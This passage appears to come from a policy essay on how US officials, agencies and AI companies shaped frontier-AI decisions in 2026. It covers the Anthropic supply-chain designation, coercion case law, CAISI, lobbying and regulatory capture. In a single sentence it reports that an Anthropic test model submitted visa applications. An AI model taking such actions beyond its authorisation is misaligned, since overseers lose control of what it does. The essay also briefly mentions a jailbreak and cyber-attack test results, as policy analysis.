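The majority reasonably argued that a commander cares much more about whether a system will work than why it stopped, but its reading is too broad. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, pointed out that under that reading, any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable becomes "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Software licences commonly restrict what customers may do. If such a restriction makes a company a security risk, the department can use the designation to win contract negotiations. Frazier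 (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for preferring a dictionary to Congress's account of the threats it had in mind.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In August the same court had held that Hesai, a Chinese company, was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the department listed it as a Chinese military company.

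The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it because the court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling goes against the wider boycott and the ban at civilian agencies.

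None of this stopped Anthropic from training or releasing a model. The designation penalized Anthropic for refusing a customer's terms, so it is evidence about officials' leverage over AI companies rather than direct control of development.

### When does a request become a threat?

Officials are allowed to ask companies for things and argue hard for them, but the Supreme Court has drawn a constitutional line at coercion, mostly in cases about speech.

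In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't ban books, but its notices thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the lists. The distributor stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship because people don't lightly ignore a public official's veiled threat to prosecute them.

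In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. A court should ask whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts look at the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

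In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts, and the plaintiffs hadn't shown that officials caused the removals they complained of or were likely to cause more. The Court therefore didn't decide whether the administration had coerced the platforms.

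The request to delay GPT-5.6 shows how hard these rules are to apply to AI. OpenAI's public account describes a polite request and mentions no penalty, which suggests persuasion. But Fable was still offline when OpenAI announced its limited preview, which suggests otherwise. The Center for American Progress points out that OpenAI had also seen officials punish Anthropic in February, the day before OpenAI signed its own classified contract with the Defense Department.

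On this evidence, a judge could reasonably find the request to be either coercion or persuasion. It would clearly be coercion if an official had said "wait, or you'll get the letter Anthropic got", and clearly persuasion if he had said "please wait two weeks while hospitals fix these flaws" and had no power to punish a refusal. Kessler's remark in July that companies know about his bureau's tools makes any later request look more like a threat.

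OpenAI would also have to show that the pressure was aimed at speech. Officials seem to have worried about hacking, and courts haven't settled whether releasing a model counts as expression. Ball told Mounk that chatbots are already a profound part of how he expresses himself, which is an argument for protecting them. But a delay that applies to everything a model might write is very different from a ban on particular content. *Vullo* would fit much better if officials refused to clear a model until it stopped criticising the president.

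If the company had no speech claim, it would need to show that officials had acted without legal authority. The Administrative Procedure Act normally allows a lawsuit only against a final decision with legal consequences. Lin decided that Hegseth's post on X met that standard because it gave contractors an order that took effect immediately. A phone call asking for a short delay probably wouldn't meet it, so officials are harder to sue when they ask informally.

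### Why companies rarely sue

In all three Supreme Court cases, the lawsuit was brought by someone other than the businesses that officials had pressured. Publishers sued over the Rhode Island lists, the NRA sued over the pressure on Lloyd's, and states and users sued over the pressure on platforms. A business that depends on officials' goodwill often finds it easier to comply than to sue.

AI companies have an even better reason to comply, because their models change faster than courts can rule. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule in Anthropic's case, even on an expedited schedule, while officials delayed GPT-5.6 for 12 days. At that pace, a ruling on the delay would have come long after OpenAI released the model. Anthropic went to court in March, when it faced a lasting exclusion, but negotiated in June to get Fable back.

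A company that wins in court can also gain little. After the NRA won at the Supreme Court, a lower court decided in 2025 that the group couldn't claim damages from Vullo because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

Customers could sue instead, as one did over Fable. *Murthy* would be less of an obstacle for a customer who wanted GPT-5.6 than it was for social media users, because OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the release at the government's request. But the customer would probably have the model by the time a judge heard the case.

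### The government's reply

The government says it may choose its own suppliers, which nobody in the Anthropic case disputes. Lin's ruling left the department free to stop using Claude. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, makes a better argument for the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that national security shouldn't end judicial review, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. Michael claimed that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time for exceptions to its red lines, which would be a serious problem in the middle of an operation.

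It is a good reason to buy from someone else, but not to take Pentagon work away from a contractor that uses Claude in an unrelated business, and the government has stopped defending that part of Hegseth's order. The department argued that cancelling its own contract wouldn't keep Claude out of products that other contractors supply. That is a real difficulty, but Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontractors and that Michael never raised the problem in his memo.

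Officials also say they must be able to act quickly. In a true emergency, the law already lets the government act first and hear objections afterwards, as it does when it freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. The argument for speed is fairly strong for Fable, because anyone with an account might have been able to use the jailbreak. It is weaker for the supply chain designation, because the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months and could have taken a few days to hear Anthropic's reply.

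## Do career civil servants make the decisions, or do political appointees?

In 2026, political appointees or President Trump made nearly all the US decisions about frontier AI for which the decision-maker is publicly known.

| Decision | Who decided | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Telling agencies to stop using Anthropic (February) | Donald Trump | Elected president |
| Calling Anthropic a supply chain risk (February and March) | Pete Hegseth, Defense Secretary | Political appointee |
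| Objecting to wider access to Mythos (April) | Unnamed White House officials | Unknown |
| Executive Order 14409 (June) | Trump | Elected president |
| Imposing and lifting export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary | Political appointee |
| Asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 (June) | Not public, though Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman | Probably appointees |
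| Designating covered frontier models | NSA director | Normally a general or admiral, chosen by the president |
| Setting dates for company safety audits (December) | Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton | Political appointee |

Secretaries sign letters that other people write, so the table can't show who made the decisions. The process the appointees followed is better evidence. Emil Michael, the appointee who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the risk assessment that should have come from the Defense Department's intelligence office, and Lutnick sent his export control letter without the optional interagency review. In both cases the appointees left out offices where career experts might have objected. Lutnick also lifted the controls himself 18 days later, which would have been harder if career staff had insisted on them.

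### CAISI's small role

CAISI would be an obvious place to look for civil servants taking over frontier AI, because its scientists test the models. The Biden administration set it up in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It developed tests and guidance but had no power to block a model. In June 2025 Lutnick removed "safety" from its name and told it to focus on security risks such as hacking and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and act as the industry's main contact in government.

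By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That figure comes from an official announcement reprinted in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's AI blog. The center did this work on a very small budget. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts that budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Mowshowitz gives $15 million, but either sum is a small fraction of the cost of one frontier model.

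The center has also struggled to keep its staff and leaders. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has filled in since. In the autumn the center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

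No statute protects CAISI from being renamed, underfunded or closed. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would establish the center in law and authorize its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

CAISI's experience is hard to reconcile with William Niskanen's theory that agencies use their special knowledge to grow. CAISI knew more about unreleased models than almost anyone else in government, but it lost influence just as those models became more dangerous.

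### Commerce against the intelligence agencies

CAISI lost influence partly because other officials wanted its role. On 5 May, it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and described itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The announcement soon disappeared from the website. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had been told to remove it while the White House worked on its executive order (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026). A Washington Post reporter blamed the removal on "sensitivities" in the office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

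An unnamed person called the wider dispute between Commerce and national security officials a "knife fight", according to a Post story that thezvi quotes. Cairncross's office had proposed a large new center to evaluate AI models, under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. Commerce officials opposed the plan. Officials also disagreed about whether testing should be mandatory.

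David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused the plan's supporters of using the alarm over Mythos to "create a permanent new infrastructure in Washington". That is close to the charge that a bureaucracy is capturing AI, but the proposal came from a political appointee's office. His warning is more plausible as a forecast, since a large testing center could easily outlast its founders.

Outsiders disagreed about which side should win. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute preferred Commerce, because security agencies had a history of opposing strong encryption and asking for back doors into private systems. Mowshowitz thought Commerce worried too much about ordinary business interests, but also feared that intelligence agencies would use AI mainly to gain an advantage over rivals.

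The June order mostly favoured the security side. It gave the main tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and did not mention CAISI. But Commerce still had the stronger legal power, and used it ten days later to take two Anthropic models offline.

In the autumn, CAISI officials received a request to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to Trump might bring the center more attention and money. Either way, career scientists would have less distance from the president's staff.

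### The Super Intelligence Force

None of the named members of Trump's AI task force is a career civil servant. Trump announced the group, called the Super Intelligence Force after his preferred term for AI, on 4 October 2026. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The vice chairs are Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks as members. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

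The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It has until mid-February 2027, 120 days later, to work out how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force asked the president's science advisers, not CAISI, to study the risks. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

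Michael's task is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week the Force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility". But the October meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, so the warning presumably relies on powers officials already have, such as export controls and government contracts.

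Michael is an awkward choice for this job. He wrote the memo behind the supply chain designation, which a federal judge ruled in August was retaliation against Anthropic, and he will now design the system through which Anthropic reports its own failures. A company that expects officials to use its reports against it has good reason to disclose as little as possible.

On 3 December the Force agreed on its first deadlines with the six companies that had signed the White House accord. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. So far the Force has used its influence over the companies to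 negotiate and hasn't written any binding rules.

### Weaker protection for independent officials

Changes in American law have also made it harder for officials to act independently. For 40 years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still consider the agency's expertise, and Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion.

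*Loper Bright* moves power from agencies to judges, whether appointees or career staff run the agency. It would matter a lot to a future AI regulator with a vaguely worded statute. It has mattered less to the events of 2026, because officials often made requests without citing any statute. The decision also rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted export controls from most of that act. The government can also still win without deference. In September the D.C. Circuit interpreted the word "manipulate" in the supply chain law for itself and agreed with Hegseth.

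On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, an independent commission, at will. Congress had allowed him to fire them only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported such protections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises it must answer to him. The majority held that executive power includes making rules for private parties, suing them and judging cases against them.

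A commission that could block AI models would almost certainly exercise that kind of power. On the same day, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keep their protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI regulator would have no such tradition. If Congress created the expert agency that some reformers want, a president could probably fire its leaders. Congress might still slow them down by requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote.

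The ruling made little difference to the decisions in the table, since the president could already fire Lutnick and Hegseth at will. It also did not decide whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officers and career civil servants from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service notes that job protection for civil servants rests largely on nineteenth-century opinions that *Slaughter* may have called into question.

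Trump has made some career officials easier to fire. An OPM rule that took effect in March created a category called Schedule Policy/Career for jobs that influence policy. On 3 June, the day after he signed the AI order, Trump moved about 8,000 employees into that category. About 97% of the positions are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale, according to FedManager's *Schedule Policy/Career Takes Effect as Agencies Begin 8,000 Employee Conversions*.

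Agencies are still supposed to hire these people on merit, but the employees can no longer appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Global Government Forum's *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms* adds that their own agencies will now investigate their whistleblower complaints, which the separate Office of Special Counsel used to handle. An official in this category who thought her agency was hiding a dangerous test result would have to take her complaint to that agency.

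The administration argues that an elected president must be able to rely on the people who carry out his policies. In the White House order *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, Trump cites a finding that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors think they could remove someone for serious misconduct. That is a real problem, but the new job category is a broad remedy. In *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles*, the Partnership for Public Service objects that the category includes lawyers who decide whether their agency's actions are legal, as well as career staff at independent commissions.

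The change is smaller than many people expected. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) notes that OPM first estimated 50,000 positions. Lawfare expects the administration to add more positions. Kupor, one of the Force's vice chairs, also oversees the new dismissal rules and sent agencies their instructions in June. Unions and public service groups renewed their lawsuit in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions Re-up Suit Against Trump Rule for Federal Worker Firings* (2026). Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) extended a legal challenge to the new order on 24 June.

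The new category probably matters less at the NSA, because federal law already denied most of its staff the right to appeal to the board unless they were veterans.

### How much do career experts still shape the outcome?

Appointees may make the final decisions but still depend heavily on what career experts tell them. The NSA is the best example. Its director decides which models count as covered but relies on technical staff who know how to build and run the classified tests, and few cabinet secretaries could check the results.

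Small technical choices can determine which companies face a review. Britain's AI Security Institute tested how often models could complete a simulated cyber attack called "The Last Ones". A late version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to results quoted by thezvi. A threshold of success in half of all attempts would cover only Mythos, while a threshold of one success would cover both models. The NSA's actual threshold is secret, but whoever sets it has to make choices like this one, and an appointee may accept what the staff recommend. Staff can also change a model's score by giving it more time or better tools.

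Career experts may have influenced the Fable dispute too. If NSA analysts were behind the agency's reported push for export controls before the launch, Lutnick may just have been following their advice. CAISI's scientists may have had the opposite effect, if they praised the safeguards as Anthropic says they did.

But the order came one day after Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury Secretary. That left little time for a new technical assessment, although the NSA could have finished one earlier. Experts also have less influence when they leave government or when the president changes his mind. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that a "talent exodus" and the administration's rapid changes of approach had made its AI policy less predictable.

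Internal records could settle much of this if they showed, for each model, when the tests finished, what the staff recommended, what the director decided and whether the White House changed anything. The timing matters because tests that came after the decision can't have caused it.

To tell who makes the decisions, we need cases where career staff and political appointees wanted different things. If the White House wanted a model released but held it back because NSA testers objected, the testers had real power, but they did not if it restricted a model they had cleared. Counting how often appointees followed the staff's advice wouldn't be enough. If they accepted 19 recommendations out of 20, the staff might be in control, or they might have learned to recommend what their bosses wanted, especially if those bosses could fire them.

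Anthropic's lawsuit has already produced this kind of evidence for the supply chain designation, and it pointed to Michael. Records of the NSA's tests are mostly classified, so congressional intelligence committees and inspectors general are better placed than journalists to find out who made the decisions there. The public will get cruder evidence when Lutnick, Clayton or Trump leaves office. Restrictions that career staff want should usually survive, while those that depended on one appointee may disappear within weeks.

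## Do companies or advocacy groups steer the regulators?

Even if political appointees make nearly all the decisions about frontier AI, they could still be following the companies' wishes. Several of them used to work in the technology industry. David Sacks ran a venture capital firm before he became Trump's AI adviser, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Two vice chairs of the Super Intelligence Force also came from the industry. Scott Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Emil Michael was a senior executive at Uber.

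Officials who used to be investors may share the industry's dislike of regulation without being lobbied. James Kwak calls this cultural capture. But a background in technology doesn't make an official friendly to every technology company, as Michael's treatment of Anthropic shows. The claim that companies steer the regulators requires evidence of what the companies did and what they got in return.

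### What two studies of capture found

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, most of them from American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

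| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby legislators and officials directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers who may influence policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for engineers and famous executives | 7 |
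| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns, or offer officials smaller favours | 4 |

Companies often try to set the agenda by telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. They also tend to argue about technical details, which they know far more about than the other people involved.

Most experts interviewed feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of those thought legal barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. This fits Carpenter and Moss's impression that firms now mostly try to weaken rules. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

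*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more alarming conclusion and calls on policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency. The team drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters stories from around four events between October 2023 and March 2025: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum.

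The results depend heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters stories, and officials moving to or from industry appeared in 24% of the forum articles and 5% of the Reuters stories. The Reuters figures are the better guide because people who worry about capture tend to share articles about it. But the Reuters sample is also selective, since the search kept only stories with words such as "openai", "musk" or "antitrust" in the headline.

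Some of the mechanisms are also very broad. They include promoting AI without good evidence, complaining publicly about unfair rules, and breaking copyright or privacy law. Ignoring copyright law doesn't in itself change what any regulator does. Two researchers labelled each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Before discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, which suggests that the categories are hard to apply.

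Both studies fall short of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof because they mostly document what companies do. The experts in Wei's study named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they did not agree on what the public interest was. Birhane and colleagues say their results don't show whether any mechanism affected a regulatory outcome, although their conclusion shows little of this caution.

Neither study could have detected official control, either. Wei asked only about the industry's influence, and none of Birhane's 27 mechanisms covers officials threatening a company. A researcher using Birhane's list to code news stories about the Fable shutdown could classify Amazon's phone calls but not Howard Lutnick's letter. The studies are more useful as a catalogue of what to look for in the events of 2026, all of which happened after the researchers had collected their evidence.

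### Lobbying and elections

American companies must regularly disclose their spending on federal lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog group POGO. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

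The newer companies are quickly catching up in lobbying spending. OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of the year, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a summary of a Financial Times report on the Norwegian technology site digi.no. Google and Microsoft spent more, about $6.5 million and $5 million, but hardly changed their budgets.

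These sums are small for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model, and they are weak evidence of who is winning. Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying in the same six months in which officials called it a supply chain risk and took two of its models offline. A company in trouble with the government hires more lobbyists, so high spending can be a sign of weakness. The totals also combine spending by companies that lobby for different things. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO points out that some of the companies favour more oversight.

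The industry's election spending was much larger and just as divided. Super PACs are political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to figures in Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of the money came through two networks:

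- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors. That total is higher partly because it covers what donors gave, not just what super PACs spent on particular races, and includes gifts to "dark money" groups that don't disclose their donors.

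Much of this money achieved little. The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, so Anthropic's side wasted its money, but Leading the Future gained little because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

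Winning close races may not have been the AI groups' main aim. Only 5% of their direct spending by late October had gone to contested general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an Intercept analysis of election filings. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) describes cryptocurrency groups doing the same, backing sure winners in order to reward loyal legislators and improve their own record. White thinks much of their influence comes from lawmakers' fear of them. If so, the November results probably weakened both industries' influence. White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) counts twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election, of which the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine. Most of the money in those races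 came from crypto.

Even a better election result would not have explained the decisions of 2026, because Lutnick and Pete Hegseth are presidential appointees. Spending on congressional races mainly affects whether Congress passes a law. Money that helps a president win is more directly connected to his appointees, and Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk gave $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election. Musk's company SpaceX later signed the White House accord, but so did Anthropic, which the administration had spent much of the year fighting.

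### The cancelled signing in May

Trump was due to sign his executive order on frontier models in May but called it off hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from industry insiders. Ordinary citizens don't have that kind of access, and no lobbying disclosure would have recorded what the callers said.

The calls may have delayed the order without changing it much, since the text Trump signed in June was nearly identical to the draft published in Politico. If the callers wanted to stop the review, they failed, and any change they won must have been small or already in that draft.

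The industry's bigger success was probably the shortening of the review from 90 days to 30. Press reports summarised by Just Security describe this change as critical to winning over sceptical companies. The companies had an obvious interest in a shorter review, but their case was also reasonable, because a 90-day review could have kept a model from the developer's partners until its successor was ready.

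To show capture, someone would need to find out why officials gave way. An internal memo saying that testers needed at least 60 days to find dangerous capabilities would be strong evidence of capture if the White House had ignored it to please the developers. But if the testers had said 30 days was enough, the companies would have corrected a bad plan.

### Amazon and the Fable shutdown

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 the day after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the jailbreak. Amazon develops its own AI models, so it looks at first as if the company used the government to shut down a competitor's model.

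However, Amazon also had a lot to lose. It has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Anthropic has committed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services, according to *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026). The timing was also bad for investors, because Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public. Gizmodo wondered why Amazon would want to damage a company whose success would make Amazon richer. Deliberately harming Anthropic would make sense only if Amazon expected to gain more from weakening a rival than it would lose on its stake and cloud business.

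Amazon may not have started the conversation. According to Fortune (2026), Politico quoted an unnamed source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Anthropic's new model. This is compatible with Amazon's public statement that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company doesn't share the details. If officials did ask, Jassy was answering a question, which is much less suspicious than volunteering a complaint about a competitor.

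Companies other than Jassy's also called, according to Axios. It matters which ones, because a bank worried about its own systems would have had very different reasons to call than a rival AI developer.

The calls plausibly prompted officials to act when they did. There is no evidence that any caller asked for a worldwide shutdown, and the order was so broad that it puzzled even some supporters of export controls. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) quotes Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California complaining that the order "even bans Canadians and Brits employed at Anthropic" from research and development. Amazon would not obviously gain from such a ban.

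So the companies seem to have reported the danger, while officials chose the response. The officials' independence is still a problem, because they acted within a day on information from Amazon, which was Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor. If they had published even a short summary of the evidence and its source, outsiders could have judged whether Amazon's interests had affected it. Companies should be able to report dangerous flaws in each other's products, but a regulator that depends on such reports needs its own staff to check them.

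### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It contained four voluntary commitments but no dates. In December the companies and the Super Intelligence Force agreed on deadlines, which Stan lists from a White House statement.

| Area | What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
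| Audit | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Technical controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Technical controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Board review | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These terms leave the companies with most of the control. Each company writes its own standards and chooses its own auditor. The board committee only has to "aim" to meet. A company could keep every promise on time without changing how it trains or releases models.

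The auditors are the weakest part of the accord. Wei and colleagues use the term "private regulator capture" for companies influencing the private bodies meant to check them, for instance by becoming so close to an auditor that the audits stop working. An auditor who finds serious faults risks losing next year's contract. Companies choose their own financial auditors too, but a public board inspects those audit firms and punishes them for bad work. Congress set up that board after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and the accord has no equivalent.

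This is good evidence that the companies are comfortable with the accord, but weaker evidence of capture. Before September, no federal rule required an AI company to hire a safety auditor, so the accord added a check, though a weak one. The evidence of capture would be stronger if the companies had talked officials out of a stricter version, or if the accord now helps them head off legislation. Some of Wei's experts saw the second risk in the voluntary commitments of 2023, which they thought would set the agenda for later regulation and reassure policymakers that the companies were acting responsibly. If the sponsors of a mandatory audit bill in the next Congress drop it because the companies already have auditors, the accord will have helped its signatories avoid a binding requirement.

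Amazon and Microsoft are not among the accord's six signatories, although both develop AI models and rent computing power to other developers.

### Do officials and leading companies gain power together?

*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, published in Just Security soon after the June executive order, argues that officials and leading AI companies could jointly build a "chokepoint" around frontier models. A chokepoint is a place in a network that others must pass through, such as a bank that handles most payments in dollars. Whoever controls it can reward friends, punish enemies and set rules for everyone else. The article also argues that it is a mistake to ask whether the government or the industry is winning.

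The argument is that the order, which is voluntary and cites no statute, can work only if the leading companies cooperate, and that they will cooperate only if they get something in return. They have invested billions of dollars and would like protection from competitors. The order gives them a part in designing the rules, because it directs agencies to write the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. It also lets them help choose the trusted partners who get each model early. Officials gain influence over a powerful technology without asking Congress or following the usual rulemaking procedures. Smaller companies and the public have no part in the arrangement.

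The article compares this to the Trump administration's offer to universities, which promised better access to federal money in return for new obligations. It also suggests that companies confident of their access to the White House may prefer such deals to a law, since a law would apply whether or not the president liked them.

OpenAI's behaviour fits the theory fairly well. Altman endorsed the order in a brief post on X, and on the same day OpenAI published a nine-page paper on governing frontier AI that also implied a network of government-approved partners. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. Just Security describes both the voluntary scheme and OpenAI's request for a mandatory one as ways for large companies to entrench themselves. On that reading, the theory is hard to disprove, because almost any position a company took would seem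 to support it. A better test is whether the insiders got protection and the outsiders lost.

The results so far are mixed. Anthropic was as much an insider as any company, yet the Commerce Department shut down its best models ten days after Trump signed the order. The August framework exempted open-weight models, so many of the leading companies' competitors can release their products without waiting.

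Other events support the theory. Officials discussed the framework with a small group of large companies and refused to show it to anyone else. Anthropic got its models back partly by offering the government more access to future ones. The accord gives Trump a public agreement on safety and lets the six signatories write their own standards.

Shared control therefore reasonably describes how officials and companies have written the rules since August. It describes the use of power in June less well, because the two sides were so unequal. Lutnick could take a product off the market in an afternoon, and he kept the right to do it again. Anthropic's main leverage was that the government wanted its technology, and that hadn't protected it from Hegseth in February. Companies that rely on access to the White House benefit from it only while they stay in favour.

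### Did AI safety advocates capture the agencies?

Sacks and some other investors say that AI safety advocates, who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, have frightened officials into regulating, and that certain companies profit from the result. Advocates aren't a regulated industry, so their influence wouldn't count as regulatory capture in the usual sense. But as with capture, proving the claim requires evidence that the advocates caused a shift in policy.

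The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how idealists and profiteers can support the same law. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal liquor when the shops were closed. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about the Baptists. Sacks in effect accused Anthropic of being both a Baptist and a bootlegger.

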